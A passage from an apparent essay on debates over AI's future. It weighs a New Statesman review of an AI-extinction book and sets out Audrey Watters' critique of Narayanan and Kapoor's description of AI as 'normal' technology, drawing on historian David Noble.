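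The New Statesman's review called *If Anyone Builds It* "not a serious book", but the British paperback is advertised as a New Statesman book of the year, according to Knihy HB's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Book-of-the-year lists often collect the choices of individual contributors, so they are weak evidence of a publication's editorial opinion.

### Audrey Watters on the word "normal"

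Watters objects to what Narayanan and Kapoor wrote after their book. In a talk on November 23, 2026, at an event series on AI in education, she asked what had changed between calling AI "snake oil" and calling it "normal". She didn't believe that AI now worked as advertised, so she suspected that people had become used to deception. After weeks of hacks and outages, she found it strange to call any of it normal.

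She agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that people who predict extinction exaggerate what AI can do and overlook society's ability to respond. But she thinks the word "normal" implies that technology advances in one direction and everyone has to adapt. She draws on the historian David Noble, who studied industrial automation in postwar America. Noble argued that engineers are not independent agents of progress, because they need the support of business owners and government agencies and so try to anticipate what those in power want.

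Watters admits that her reading may be ungenerous, and it is ungenerous in taking "normal" to mean mainstream and mundane, a meaning Narayanan and Kapoor have expressly rejected. Her objection is stronger against their assumptions that AI will spread and that wider use is generally good. A school deciding whether to use AI at all would learn more from their earlier work on predictive software, which gives reasons to refuse some products outright.
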